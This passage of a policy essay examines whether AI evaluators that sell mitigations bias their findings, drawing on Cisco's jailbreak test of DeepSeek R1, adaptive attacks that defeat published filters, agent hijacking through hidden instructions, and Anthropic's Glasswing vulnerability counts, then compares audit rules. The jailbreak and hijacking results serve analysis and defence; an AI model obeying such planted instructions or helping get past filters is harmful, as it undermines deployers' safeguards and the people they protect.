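Many accreditors and hospitals argued that firewalls already solved the problem. One commenter wrote that consulting cannot bias an inspection if the inspectors do not know what the consultants discussed with the hospital. CMS replied that the conflict might affect the decision to accredit, even if it did not affect the details of the inspection. This is a fair answer, because a firewall around inspectors does not stop the people who weigh their findings from knowing about the consulting. But CMS gave no example of a decision distorted in this way.

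A more awkward objection was that the rule could weaken the firewalls it requires. Consultants can obey the 12-month limit only if they know when a hospital's next inspection is due, which a strict firewall would keep from them. CMS agreed that consultants would need the dates, but thought hospitals could supply most of the information. It saw little harm if the inspection side occasionally had to supply the rest.

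Hospitals also said that they most need advice just before an inspection, and that nobody understands an accreditor's standards better than the accreditor. CMS answered that hospitals could hire an independent consultant or another accreditor at any time, and that last-minute changes tend not to last. Commenters found it inconsistent that CMS wanted the first inspection to show a hospital's normal condition, without coaching, but let independent consultants coach the hospital until the day before. CMS replied that independent consultants have no conflict of interest and that it has no power to regulate them. This reply justifies the limit as a way to reduce conflicts of interest, but not as a way to see hospitals in their normal condition.

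Some commenters expected costs to rise. CMS doubted it, because hospitals would still have plenty of consultants to choose from and did not have to buy advice. It also warned accreditors not to raise their inspection fees to recover lost consulting profits. Other commenters said Congress had never authorised CMS to decide what accreditors may sell, but CMS disagreed. Accreditors with long consulting contracts asked for an exemption until those contracts ended, and CMS refused.

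CMS based its case mostly on incentives. When one commenter worried that small facilities could not afford consulting, CMS said it had seen no evidence that large providers that bought consulting consistently did better in inspections than small ones that did not. That comparison does not rule out leniency toward clients, since large and small facilities differ in many ways, but CMS limited the conflict of interest without first showing that it had biased any results.

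### How anyone could tell whether it works

The limits have not yet taken effect, so there are no results. The most useful test would compare missed deficiencies at consulting clients with those at other facilities inspected by the same accreditor, before and after June 2027. The rule should provide some of the data for this, because accreditors must tell CMS on request which facilities bought consulting, and when. But CMS says it has no plans to publish this information.

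The other half of the comparison will be harder to obtain. CMS suspended its repeat inspections during the pandemic, and the new rule replaces them with accompanied visits, so there is no recent baseline. Accreditors' inspectors may also be more thorough when a government inspector accompanies them, so the new scores could make accreditors look stricter than they are on an ordinary visit.

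## Is there evidence that AI evaluators who sell mitigations bias their findings?

The clearest evidence would come from giving the same AI system to evaluators that sell mitigations and evaluators that don't, then having someone else check their findings. It would suggest inflation if the sellers reported more severe problems but fewer of them proved real, and leniency if the sellers missed more real problems. The number of dangers a vendor reports is very weak evidence of bias, because the vendor may just be good at finding them.

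None of the cases below meets this standard. The testers used different versions of a system or different methods, and in one case both testers had a reason to want the same answer. But the cases can still be used to check particular claims. In the two best-documented cases, the basic measurements hold up fairly well, but the accompanying severity ratings, explanations or recommendations went further than the evidence, in a direction that suited what the tester sells.

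### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones and reportedly cost far less to train. On 31 January, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1's safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Cisco's researchers came from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco had recently acquired.

The researchers drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400. For each one, an automated method searched for a jailbreak, a phrasing of the request that gets past the model's refusal. It succeeded with all 50. According to SecurityWeek, the same method succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models.

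Cisco wrote that the test method was similar to the one in its AI Defense product, and that the findings reaffirmed "the importance of enterprises using third-party guardrails". Guardrails are filters and similar controls around a model, and Cisco sells them.

Eight months later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The table compares the two tests, using figures from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

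| | Cisco, January 2025 | CAISI, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model | R1 | R1-0528, a later version and the most secure of three that CAISI tested |
| Attack | Automated search for a jailbreak for each request | One common jailbreaking technique |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 100% | 94% |
| Comparison models | 26% for o1, 36% to 96% for others | 8% for US reference models |

These figures don't suggest that Cisco badly exaggerated R1's weakness. CAISI, which sells no filters, tested a newer version and found it almost as weak. But the tests differ too much to reveal a small exaggeration. They used different attacks on different versions, and the American models in CAISI's comparison were mostly newer than those in Cisco's.

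CAISI wasn't neutral either. The president's AI plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". Cisco and CAISI both had something to gain from a poor result for DeepSeek, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between testers with opposite interests. Comparing results from such testers is possible, as NIST later did when it set its results for DeepSeek V4 beside the developer's own, but that comparison covered the model's capabilities rather than its risks.

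Other testers also found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak, so the weakness seems to have been real. AppSOC, another security company, reported a 91% failure rate for R1, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the later V4-Pro and reports in *Security Stress Test* that even low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

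Cisco's interpretation of the measurement is less secure. With 50 requests, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate between about 93% and 100%. Futurism noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 96%, so it and R1 differed by only two requests out of 50. Cisco wrote that R1 "contrasts starkly" with other leading models, which had shown "at least partial resistance", but Llama had shown very little.

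Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't have versions of the same model with different training. Llama's score counts against the explanation, since Meta had spent heavily on training it.

The recommendation to buy third-party guardrails had the least support. The researchers didn't test R1 with a guardrail, so they couldn't say whether one would have helped or whether a worried customer should have chosen o1 instead. If selling guardrails biased Cisco's report, the bias more likely affected this recommendation than the 100% figure.

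### Vendors that test their own filters

A company has an incentive to report few failures when it tests its own filter and many when it tests its rivals'. Even a scrupulous vendor has trouble testing its own filter, because the attacks it will think to try are the ones it already knew about and built the filter to stop.

In a 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences for language models, including several filters. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In most of the original tests, the reported attack success rate was close to zero.

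The large gap between inside and outside tests doesn't measure commercial bias, because the 12 included academic projects with nothing to sell, and the outsiders used stronger attacks than the original testers had. Several of the outsiders also worked for AI developers that sell their own safeguards. Buyers can still learn from the gap that two vendors' failure rates are comparable only if both filters faced the same attacks and neither vendor chose them.

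### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to release this model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious ones. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can check only the results for open-source software, because flaws that partner companies find in their own products stay private.

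Anthropic sells a related product that, according to its *Claude Security*, searches a customer's code for flaws, rates their severity and proposes patches. Customers have been able to use a newer model, Mythos 5, through it since August 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes some of this help that the company gives away, including $4 million in donations and a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. But the more dangerous flaws Claude seems to find, the more a company will want Claude to look for them in its own code.

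The table shows Anthropic's (2026) running count as of 2 November 2026. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed flaws that the firms confirmed | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
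| Reported flaws that maintainers have patched | 629 |

A week later the security company VulnCheck published a critical analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity compared the 37,966 findings with the 217 fixes and wrote that this "looks like a staggering failure to me". VulnCheck also reported that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Garrity could trace to Anthropic.

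The comparison with fixes is unfair to Anthropic in several ways. The 217 are only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and Cornelißen found that Anthropic counts 629 patches in all. Maintainers couldn't have fixed most of the 37,966, because nobody had reported them yet. Reports that remain unfixed may still describe real flaws, since a volunteer with 50 reports and one free evening won't get to them all. The small number of exploited flaws also proves little, because people report flaws privately to get them fixed before attackers find them.

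VulnCheck also seems to have misread a jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, but Garrity took the jump as a sign that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. The duplicates do show that Anthropic had been counting some flaws more than once. When it stopped, three of its published totals fell, and it explained why.

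The 94.2% figure deserves more suspicion. The outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look serious, so the rest may well contain a higher share of false alarms. The figure also includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Anthropic calls it only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable. Anthropic also chose the six firms that do the reviewing, which is close to an arrangement where the company being audited pays its auditor.

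### Severity ratings and the curl project

The best evidence of inflation in Glasswing comes from its severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic has acknowledged that some maintainers find its ratings too high.

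Part of this gap could arise without any general tendency to exaggerate. Suppose Claude's ratings are right on average but sometimes too high or too low. If Anthropic mainly reports the flaws that Claude rated high, it will report many that Claude overrated, and maintainers will then mark them down. Maintainers may also prefer not to call a flaw in their own software critical. On the other hand, maintainers usually give their rating in a published security advisory, so the comparison leaves out many reports that they dismissed.

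The ratings probably overstated the danger, but nothing shows that the wish to sell Claude Security caused this. Garrity thinks the model may simply have had poor instructions for rating severity.

Curl is a free tool that a vast number of devices use to transfer data. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received reports of five flaws that Mythos had marked as confirmed. His team checked them and found one low-severity security flaw, one ordinary bug and three false alarms (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*).

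The model may have missed more flaws in curl than it exaggerated. Volunteers then searched the code themselves, and the next release fixed 18 more flaws, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

In October curl joined a service in which Anthropic sends findings, often without outside review, to projects that ask for them. Stenberg reports that 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a problem of some kind. But of the 34 reports that curl had published, VulnCheck counted only six that curl accepted as security flaws, all of low severity. Curl decided 19 were not security flaws and had yet to decide on the other nine, so it accepted 24% of the 25 it had decided on. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg called the severity "trivial" and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part.

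Curl is a single project, and people have examined its code unusually closely for decades, so other projects may have more serious flaws left to find. Anthropic's public list includes critical flaws in widely used software such as OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

Nearly everyone who has assessed Glasswing also sells something related. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, and Garrity's September post ends with an invitation to try it. Customers are more likely to want that data if AI finds many flaws and few of them matter. Cornelißen, who corrected some of VulnCheck's errors, runs a small service that also uses AI to find flaws, and he compares its results favourably with Anthropic's. The Hacker News (2026) reports that XBOW, which sells automated security testing, called Mythos Preview "a major advance". Readers could catch VulnCheck's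 mistakes because Anthropic had published its counts and definitions in more detail than most vendors do.

### Inflated estimates of cybercrime

Inflated numbers were a problem in security long before the field dealt with AI. In 2011, Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley examined estimates of the money people lose to cybercrime. Security companies often cite such estimates, many of which come from surveys.

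Most people lose nothing to cybercrime and a few lose a lot, so one or two survey answers can make up most of the estimated total. Suppose one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000. Scaled up to 200 million adults, that unchecked answer adds $10 billion to the estimate. Honest mistakes don't cancel out, because people can wrongly report a huge loss but can't report one below zero.

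Such an estimate can be far too high without anyone lying, and a company that sells protection has little reason to question it. A careless reader could make a similar mistake with Anthropic's figures by applying the 94.2% to all 37,966 possible flaws, which would give nearly 36,000 real ones. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't do this, but a headline that cites the 37,966 encourages the mistake.

### Pressure to be lenient

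Outside evaluators of the most advanced models face pressure in the other direction, because the developer controls much of what they can find and publish. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Evaluators can often query a model but not examine its internal workings, and they know little about how the developer trained it.

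Short tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, an evaluator with time for 500 runs has a 61% chance of never seeing it. With 3,000 runs the chance falls to 5%. If the behaviour never appears, the evaluator can truthfully write "we did not observe this behaviour" after either test, and few readers will ask how many runs there were.

Charnock and colleagues argue that more access would also reduce false alarms, because evaluators could rerun surprising results and understand the system better, so it would not always make a model look worse. The paper also notes that evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and that the developer has to assign staff to support them. A tight deadline may therefore reflect a launch date or a shortage of staff rather than a wish for a favourable report.

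Developers also "can substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use confidential information, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their contracts with evaluators are rarely public, so readers usually can't tell whether the developer ruled out certain tests or softened a finding. An evaluator that needs the same developer's permission to test the next model may also soften its wording without being asked.

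This is evidence that developers have the means to obtain lenient reports, but it doesn't show how often they do. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has its own conflict of interest. It calls for many more audits, and its long list of contributors includes staff of Apollo, METR, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, which could all gain work from those audits.

### Misleading without a false statement

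An evaluator can push a conclusion in either direction without reporting anything untrue, through the choice of risks, attacks and comparisons.

A vendor whose product filters harmful text has an obvious reason to test only whether a model produces such text. Cisco tested whether R1 would answer harmful requests, which matters a lot to a company that runs a public chatbot. A company that uses a model to process invoices should worry more about hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a document take over the AI agent that reads it. NIST tested for both risks and found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on the American models.

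The choice of attack can matter even more. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused every harmful request that FAR.AI put to it directly, but nearly all the requests succeeded when FAR.AI used jailbreaks. A developer could report the first result and a filter vendor the second. Cisco's own *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that single-message tests and longer conversations ranked the same models differently. A tester who ran both kinds of test could choose which model came out ahead by publishing only one.

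Baselines work the same way. R1's failure rate was 74 percentage points worse than o1's but only four points worse than Llama's. In Glasswing, the choice is which number to divide by:

| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed flaws that the firms confirmed | 6,009 ÷ 6,376 | 94% |
| Reported flaws that maintainers have patched | 629 ÷ 5,087 | 12% |
| Possible flaws that the ledger marks as fixed | 217 ÷ 37,966 | 0.6% |

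All three shares are correct, but the first makes Claude look excellent at finding flaws, while the last makes the project look like a waste of time.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to test a model before or after mitigation. Testing before mitigation measures what the model could do if somebody removed or bypassed its safeguards, while testing afterwards measures whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers reported only one type of result. As of early 2025, OpenAI had published both for o1, Anthropic only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3.5, and Google only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5.

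To show why both matter, the FAR.AI researchers quizzed four models on potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, then asked for the same knowledge through harmful requests.

| Model | Correct answers in the quiz | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous in the quiz, and o1 looks as safe as Gemini in the second test. Only the two results together show that o1's safety depended heavily on its safeguards, while Gemini also had less relevant knowledge. The quiz is a rough substitute for testing the models before mitigation, because FAR.AI had no access to them without their safeguards.

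A seller can exploit the choice of baseline. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60% of harmful requests with no safeguards, 6% with the developer's own, and 3% when the customer also buys a vendor's filter. The vendor can advertise a fall from 60% to 3%, but the customer already has the developer's safeguards and would be paying for a fall from 6% to 3%. A developer that wants to play down the risk would publish only the 6%, although the 60% matters if someone steals the model and removes the safeguards. If an evaluator reports all three figures, neither the vendor nor the developer can easily mislead readers.

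### A study that could measure the bias

A government institute or a foundation could test for bias directly. It would build, say, four AI agents with known weaknesses and hire firms, half of them sellers of mitigations, to test identical copies. It would randomly assign each firm one of the four agents. The firms would agree beforehand to take on a disguised client at some point during the year, so they wouldn't know which job was the study.

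Each firm would report its findings and say which it considered severe. An assistant would remove the firm's name, its severity ratings and any sales material, and pass the findings in random order to a panel. The panel would try to reproduce each finding and rate its severity. The main outcome would be yield, meaning the share of a firm's "severe" findings that the panel also judged real and severe.

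Suppose the true yield is 70% for firms that sell nothing and 55% for vendors. The usual formula for the number of findings needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two yields. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these yields, *n* is 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 severe findings per group.

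Findings from the same firm resemble each other because a cautious firm will be cautious throughout. If each firm reports eight severe findings and the correlation between them is 0.1, the study needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many findings as it would if they were independent. Each group would then need 272 findings, or 34 firms.

Finding 34 capable firms that sell no mitigation would be hard. Giving each firm more work would help only to a limited extent, because each group needs 16 + 144/*m* firms, where *m* is the number of severe findings per firm, and that is always more than 16. Firms that choose to sell mitigations may also differ from the others in skill or outlook, and randomly allocating the agents wouldn't remove those differences.

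The Chinese experiments with patients who planned to buy their drugs elsewhere suggest a better version. Each vendor would test two agents of similar difficulty for two disguised clients, with the agents randomly assigned to the clients. One client would say at the start that it had to buy any remedy from another supplier, and the other would say nothing. Comparing each vendor's findings for the two clients would cancel out lasting differences between firms. Under the same assumptions, and if the chance of a sale affects all vendors about equally, this version needs 144 findings for each kind of client, which eighteen vendors could supply. It doesn't require firms that sell nothing.

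Yield alone would not reveal leniency, since a firm can get a perfect yield by reporting one obvious problem and ignoring the rest. The panel should therefore also count the built-in weaknesses each firm failed to report.

The study could still miss a moderate bias. In the knee-scan study, the gap in yield was only eight percentage points (67% versus 75%). To detect a gap of that size between AI evaluators, the first design would need about 500 findings per group before the adjustment for similar findings, roughly three times the number calculated above.

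## What may an AI evaluator sell under current rules, and do the rules follow what worked in medicine?

Most current rules let an AI evaluator sell mitigations, even to a developer whose system it has just assessed. They focus more on other conflicts, such as fees that depend on the result or shares in the company being tested. Two European laws restrict what an assessor may sell, but neither covers most tests of frontier models.

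### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company runs its own safety controls, an internal team checks them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives reports from the other three. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

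*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but set no deadline for the auditor to finish. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are due a month later, on 31 January, so a company may have to choose its auditor before it has settled what the auditor will check.

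The accord has no test of independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One of Desai's examples is a firm assessing controls it helped design. Patrick Sullivan's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) also calls for rules for the auditors. It adds that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

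Both critics' firms would probably gain business from rules that favoured accredited auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and Sullivan works for A-LIGN, another audit firm. But anyone can check the main criticism against the two-page accord. Desai's remedies are also fairly mild. They include disclosing commercial relationships before the work starts, documenting how the assessor manages conflicts, and having someone independent review the assessor's work.

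The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards. If those standards define independence, the audited companies will be writing the rule for their own auditors.

### The Illinois law

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The equivalent laws in California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). The annual audits in Illinois begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls.

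The auditor also recommends improvements where appropriate, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to a state agency and the attorney general. An auditor that sold monitors could therefore recommend better monitoring in a document the developer's customers can read.

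Whether the law would prevent the sale depends on what counts as a financial interest. Latham & Watkins reports that a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. Shares in the developer clearly count, but a contract to supply it with a monitor might not. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, reports a broader restriction, under which the only permitted financial interest is payment for the audit. That restriction would probably disqualify an auditor with a monitoring contract.

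Because the audits are annual, the broader version would make an auditor choose between selling to a developer and continuing to audit it. That restriction is useful, but it could fail in the auditor's final year with the developer. If a monitoring contract is worth more than the next audit, the auditor could exaggerate a weakness, give up the audit work and sell the developer a monitor.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes a requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This wording might also matter because, in accountancy, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of rules that includes independence from the client. AI evaluation has no equivalent yet. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act directs the state's emergency management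 agency to issue guidance, which could settle some of these questions before 2028.

### Europe's limits on consulting

The strictest rule is Article 31 of the EU AI Act. It applies to notified bodies, the organisations that governments designate to check whether high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems. They must also avoid any activity, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with their independent judgement.

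This rule comes close to structural separation. It would also cover conflicts unrelated to selling a remedy. For example, if the rule applied to OpenAI's outside assessors, Goodfire might have trouble qualifying while Anthropic held a stake in it.

The strictest rule on selling, which applies to notified bodies, does not cover the evaluators whose reports receive the most attention. Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, and providers may assess many kinds of high-risk system themselves, including those for hiring and education.

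Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can instead sign the EU's code of practice, published in 2025, which commits them to having independent outside evaluators test those models. Evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. These qualifications do not bar an evaluator from also selling mitigations. A developer may go without an outside evaluator if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty.

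The EU's Digital Services Act has a more detailed rule on selling. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the auditor must not have sold the platform any other service related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

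The waiting period before an audit mainly limits leniency, because an auditor that advised the platform last month would be judging its own work. The waiting period afterwards limits exaggerated findings, because an auditor that finds a serious fault cannot immediately sell the repair. America's new rule for hospital accreditors only requires a waiting period before the review, so an accreditor can sell help with the faults it has just found.

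With annual audits, the two waiting periods also overlap, so an auditor that keeps the same platform as a client can't sell it related services until a year after the last audit. That would be a good model for AI evaluators who test one developer's models repeatedly. It would be less effective for an evaluator hired for a single test, who would only have to wait a year.

### Voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written its own standard, AEF-1. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard sets minimum conditions for individual evaluations, covering access, resources, transparent methods and the evaluator's freedom to reach its own conclusions.

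SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks companies to cover its costs for some work and takes no money for the rest. It reports which arrangement applied, refuses funding that depends on the results, and does not let developers control its research. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings.

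These practices mostly address the developer's money and influence. None of the published examples restricts what an evaluator may sell. SecureBio also discloses other potential conflicts of interest, so an evaluator that sells a monitor could probably follow the same practices by disclosing the product.

Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter system in which auditors would be "free from commercial or political influence". Taken literally, that would separate assurance from consulting, because an auditor that hopes to sell a client advice is under commercial influence. Their safeguards include compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose an accreditation programme and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

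The table sorts the rules by how they treat an assessor's other business.

| Type of rule | Where it applies | What it means for sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling | EU AI Act, notified bodies | No consultancy or other work that might conflict with independent judgement |
| Possible ban | Illinois, from 2028 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; may or may not cover a sales contract |
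| Waiting period | EU Digital Services Act | No related services to the platform for 12 months before and after the audit |
| Waiting period for staff, plus disclosure | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Auditors disclose financial relationships; people wait before changing sides |
| Disclosure | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Evaluator may sell, but declares potential conflicts |
| Firewall | None of these rules relies mainly on one | – |
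| Nothing specific | White House accord; EU code of practice; California and New York laws | Evaluator may sell |

### How the rules compare with the medical record

The AI rules follow medicine most closely on ownership. Illinois has banned financial interests between auditor and developer, much as the Stark law restricts doctors' stakes in outside scanning centres. But the Stark law lets a practice profit from its own scanner, and an AI evaluator that owns no shares in other companies can likewise profit from selling its own product.

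In medicine, advice changed most clearly when the adviser actually lost the profit from the sale, as at the Taiwanese clinics without a pharmacist. An equivalent rule for AI would also cover companies linked to the evaluator by ownership, as Medicare's sleep-test rule does for suppliers of breathing machines. None of the AI rules clearly stops an evaluator's sister company from selling a monitor.

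How broadly a rule applies also matters. When Chinese hospitals lost their profit on drugs, they sold more tests instead. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by covering any activity that might conflict with independent judgement, and the Digital Services Act covers all services related to the audit.

Voluntary AI standards rely heavily on disclosure, which worked best in experiments where advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. A standard disclosure form on the front of every evaluation report would probably work better than a general statement on the evaluator's website, because readers would notice if part of the form were left blank.

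Nobody has yet measured whether any of these AI rules changes what evaluators report. Evidence from medicine is only a partial substitute, because the evidence on bans is thin for scanners and better, but mixed, for drugs.

An independence rule also cannot make an audit useful if it examines the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer, which is stricter than most of the rules above, but the audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

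### How far medicine is a guide

The comparison with medicine is weakest when the client is an AI developer. A patient usually knows far less than the doctor, but OpenAI's safety staff know more about its models than any visiting evaluator. Mothers who were doctors had a lower caesarean rate, which suggests that it is harder to sell experts services they don't need. So a developer should be fairly good at spotting an unnecessary monitor.

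Most companies that use AI are much more like ordinary patients than the developer is. A bank that installs a coding agent, for example, may have nobody who can judge an evaluator's report about the underlying model. The rules above mostly don't cover these companies. They restrict dealings between the evaluator and the developer, but the evaluator may find its best customers among the companies that use the developer's models.

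Insurance is another difference. An insured patient pays only part of the price of a scan, so has less reason to question it, while a company that buys a monitor pays the full price. This should discourage overselling, but probably not by much. Dental patients in Zurich pay nearly the full cost themselves, and many dentists there still recommended unneeded fillings.

Medicine and AI evaluation differ most in who is harmed by a missed problem. A patient whose doctor overlooks a blocked artery bears the harm, and so has a strong reason to want an accurate diagnosis. If an evaluator overlooks a dangerous ability in an AI model, much of the harm may fall on people who never chose the model, and the developer may prefer not to hear about the problem before a launch. Most of the medical evidence concerns too much treatment, so it is a better guide to whether evaluators will exaggerate problems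 than to whether they will go easy on clients. Vehicle inspections and hospital accreditation are closer comparisons, because the client wants to pass and other people bear much of the risk.

But AI buyers share the patient's central problem of being unable to judge how serious a finding is. Even maintainers who knew their code extremely well often disagreed with Claude about how severe the code's flaws were. A company with less expertise would have had little basis for choosing between the two ratings, and the price of the remedy depends largely on which one it believes.

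Expertise is also scarce in both fields. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. It adds that developers sometimes bring in these organisations to design a specialised test or to help their own testing teams during a busy period. An evaluator that designs a developer's test and is later asked to confirm the results has a conflict of interest, even if it sells no product.

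### Testing the same model twice

AI has one large advantage over medicine, which is that a developer can keep a copy of a model and let a second evaluator repeat the test. After surgery, nobody can return the patient to their earlier condition to find out whether the operation was necessary.

Suppose an evaluator reports that an attack succeeds 40% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. A second tester who tries the attack 100 times will usually see between 12 and 28 successes, so the exaggeration should be obvious. Repeating the attack would not show whether the first evaluator exaggerated what an attacker could do after succeeding.

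Retesting works better alongside a ban on sales. In the earlier worked example, the chance of catching a false report was 10%. It had to reach 20% to deter inflation if the evaluator could sell a fix, but only just over 12% to deter both inflation and leniency under a ban. Now suppose a regulator picks a share *r* of reports at random for retesting, and a retest exposes half of the false ones. The chance of being caught becomes

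1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.5*r*)

Without the ban, the regulator must retest about 22% of reports to reach the required 20%, compared with about 4.4% with the ban. The exact figures depend on the example's invented numbers.

In practice, repeating a test is harder than this. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a tester may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, and often cannot get them. Results can change with the wording of a request or the model's settings, and a model may answer the same request differently each time. A failed repeat is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove bias.

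SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private so that developers can't train their models to pass them. That makes its results more trustworthy in one way, but other evaluators can't repeat the tests unless they see those tasks. A public institute could solve much of this problem by holding copies in confidence.

The second tester also needs the means to run the model. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In one, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and translated test data, but there is no record of it running the models. Evaluators who don't run the models can contribute a great deal to a test and still be unable to check its results. Retesting is an advantage of AI only if developers, or the governments that regulate them, give more than one organisation enough access.

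### Would separation waste scarce expertise?

The main objection to separating evaluation from sales is that building defences teaches people what to look for. Someone who has tried to build a monitor knows which dangerous actions monitors tend to miss. If only a few hundred people can do this work well, a rule that makes them choose between building and testing could leave both jobs to weaker teams. Another objection is that product income from other customers could make an evaluator less dependent on the developers it tests.

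Afendulis and Kessler's study of heart patients offers some support for the first part of this. Bypass patients did better when an interventional cardiologist had diagnosed them.

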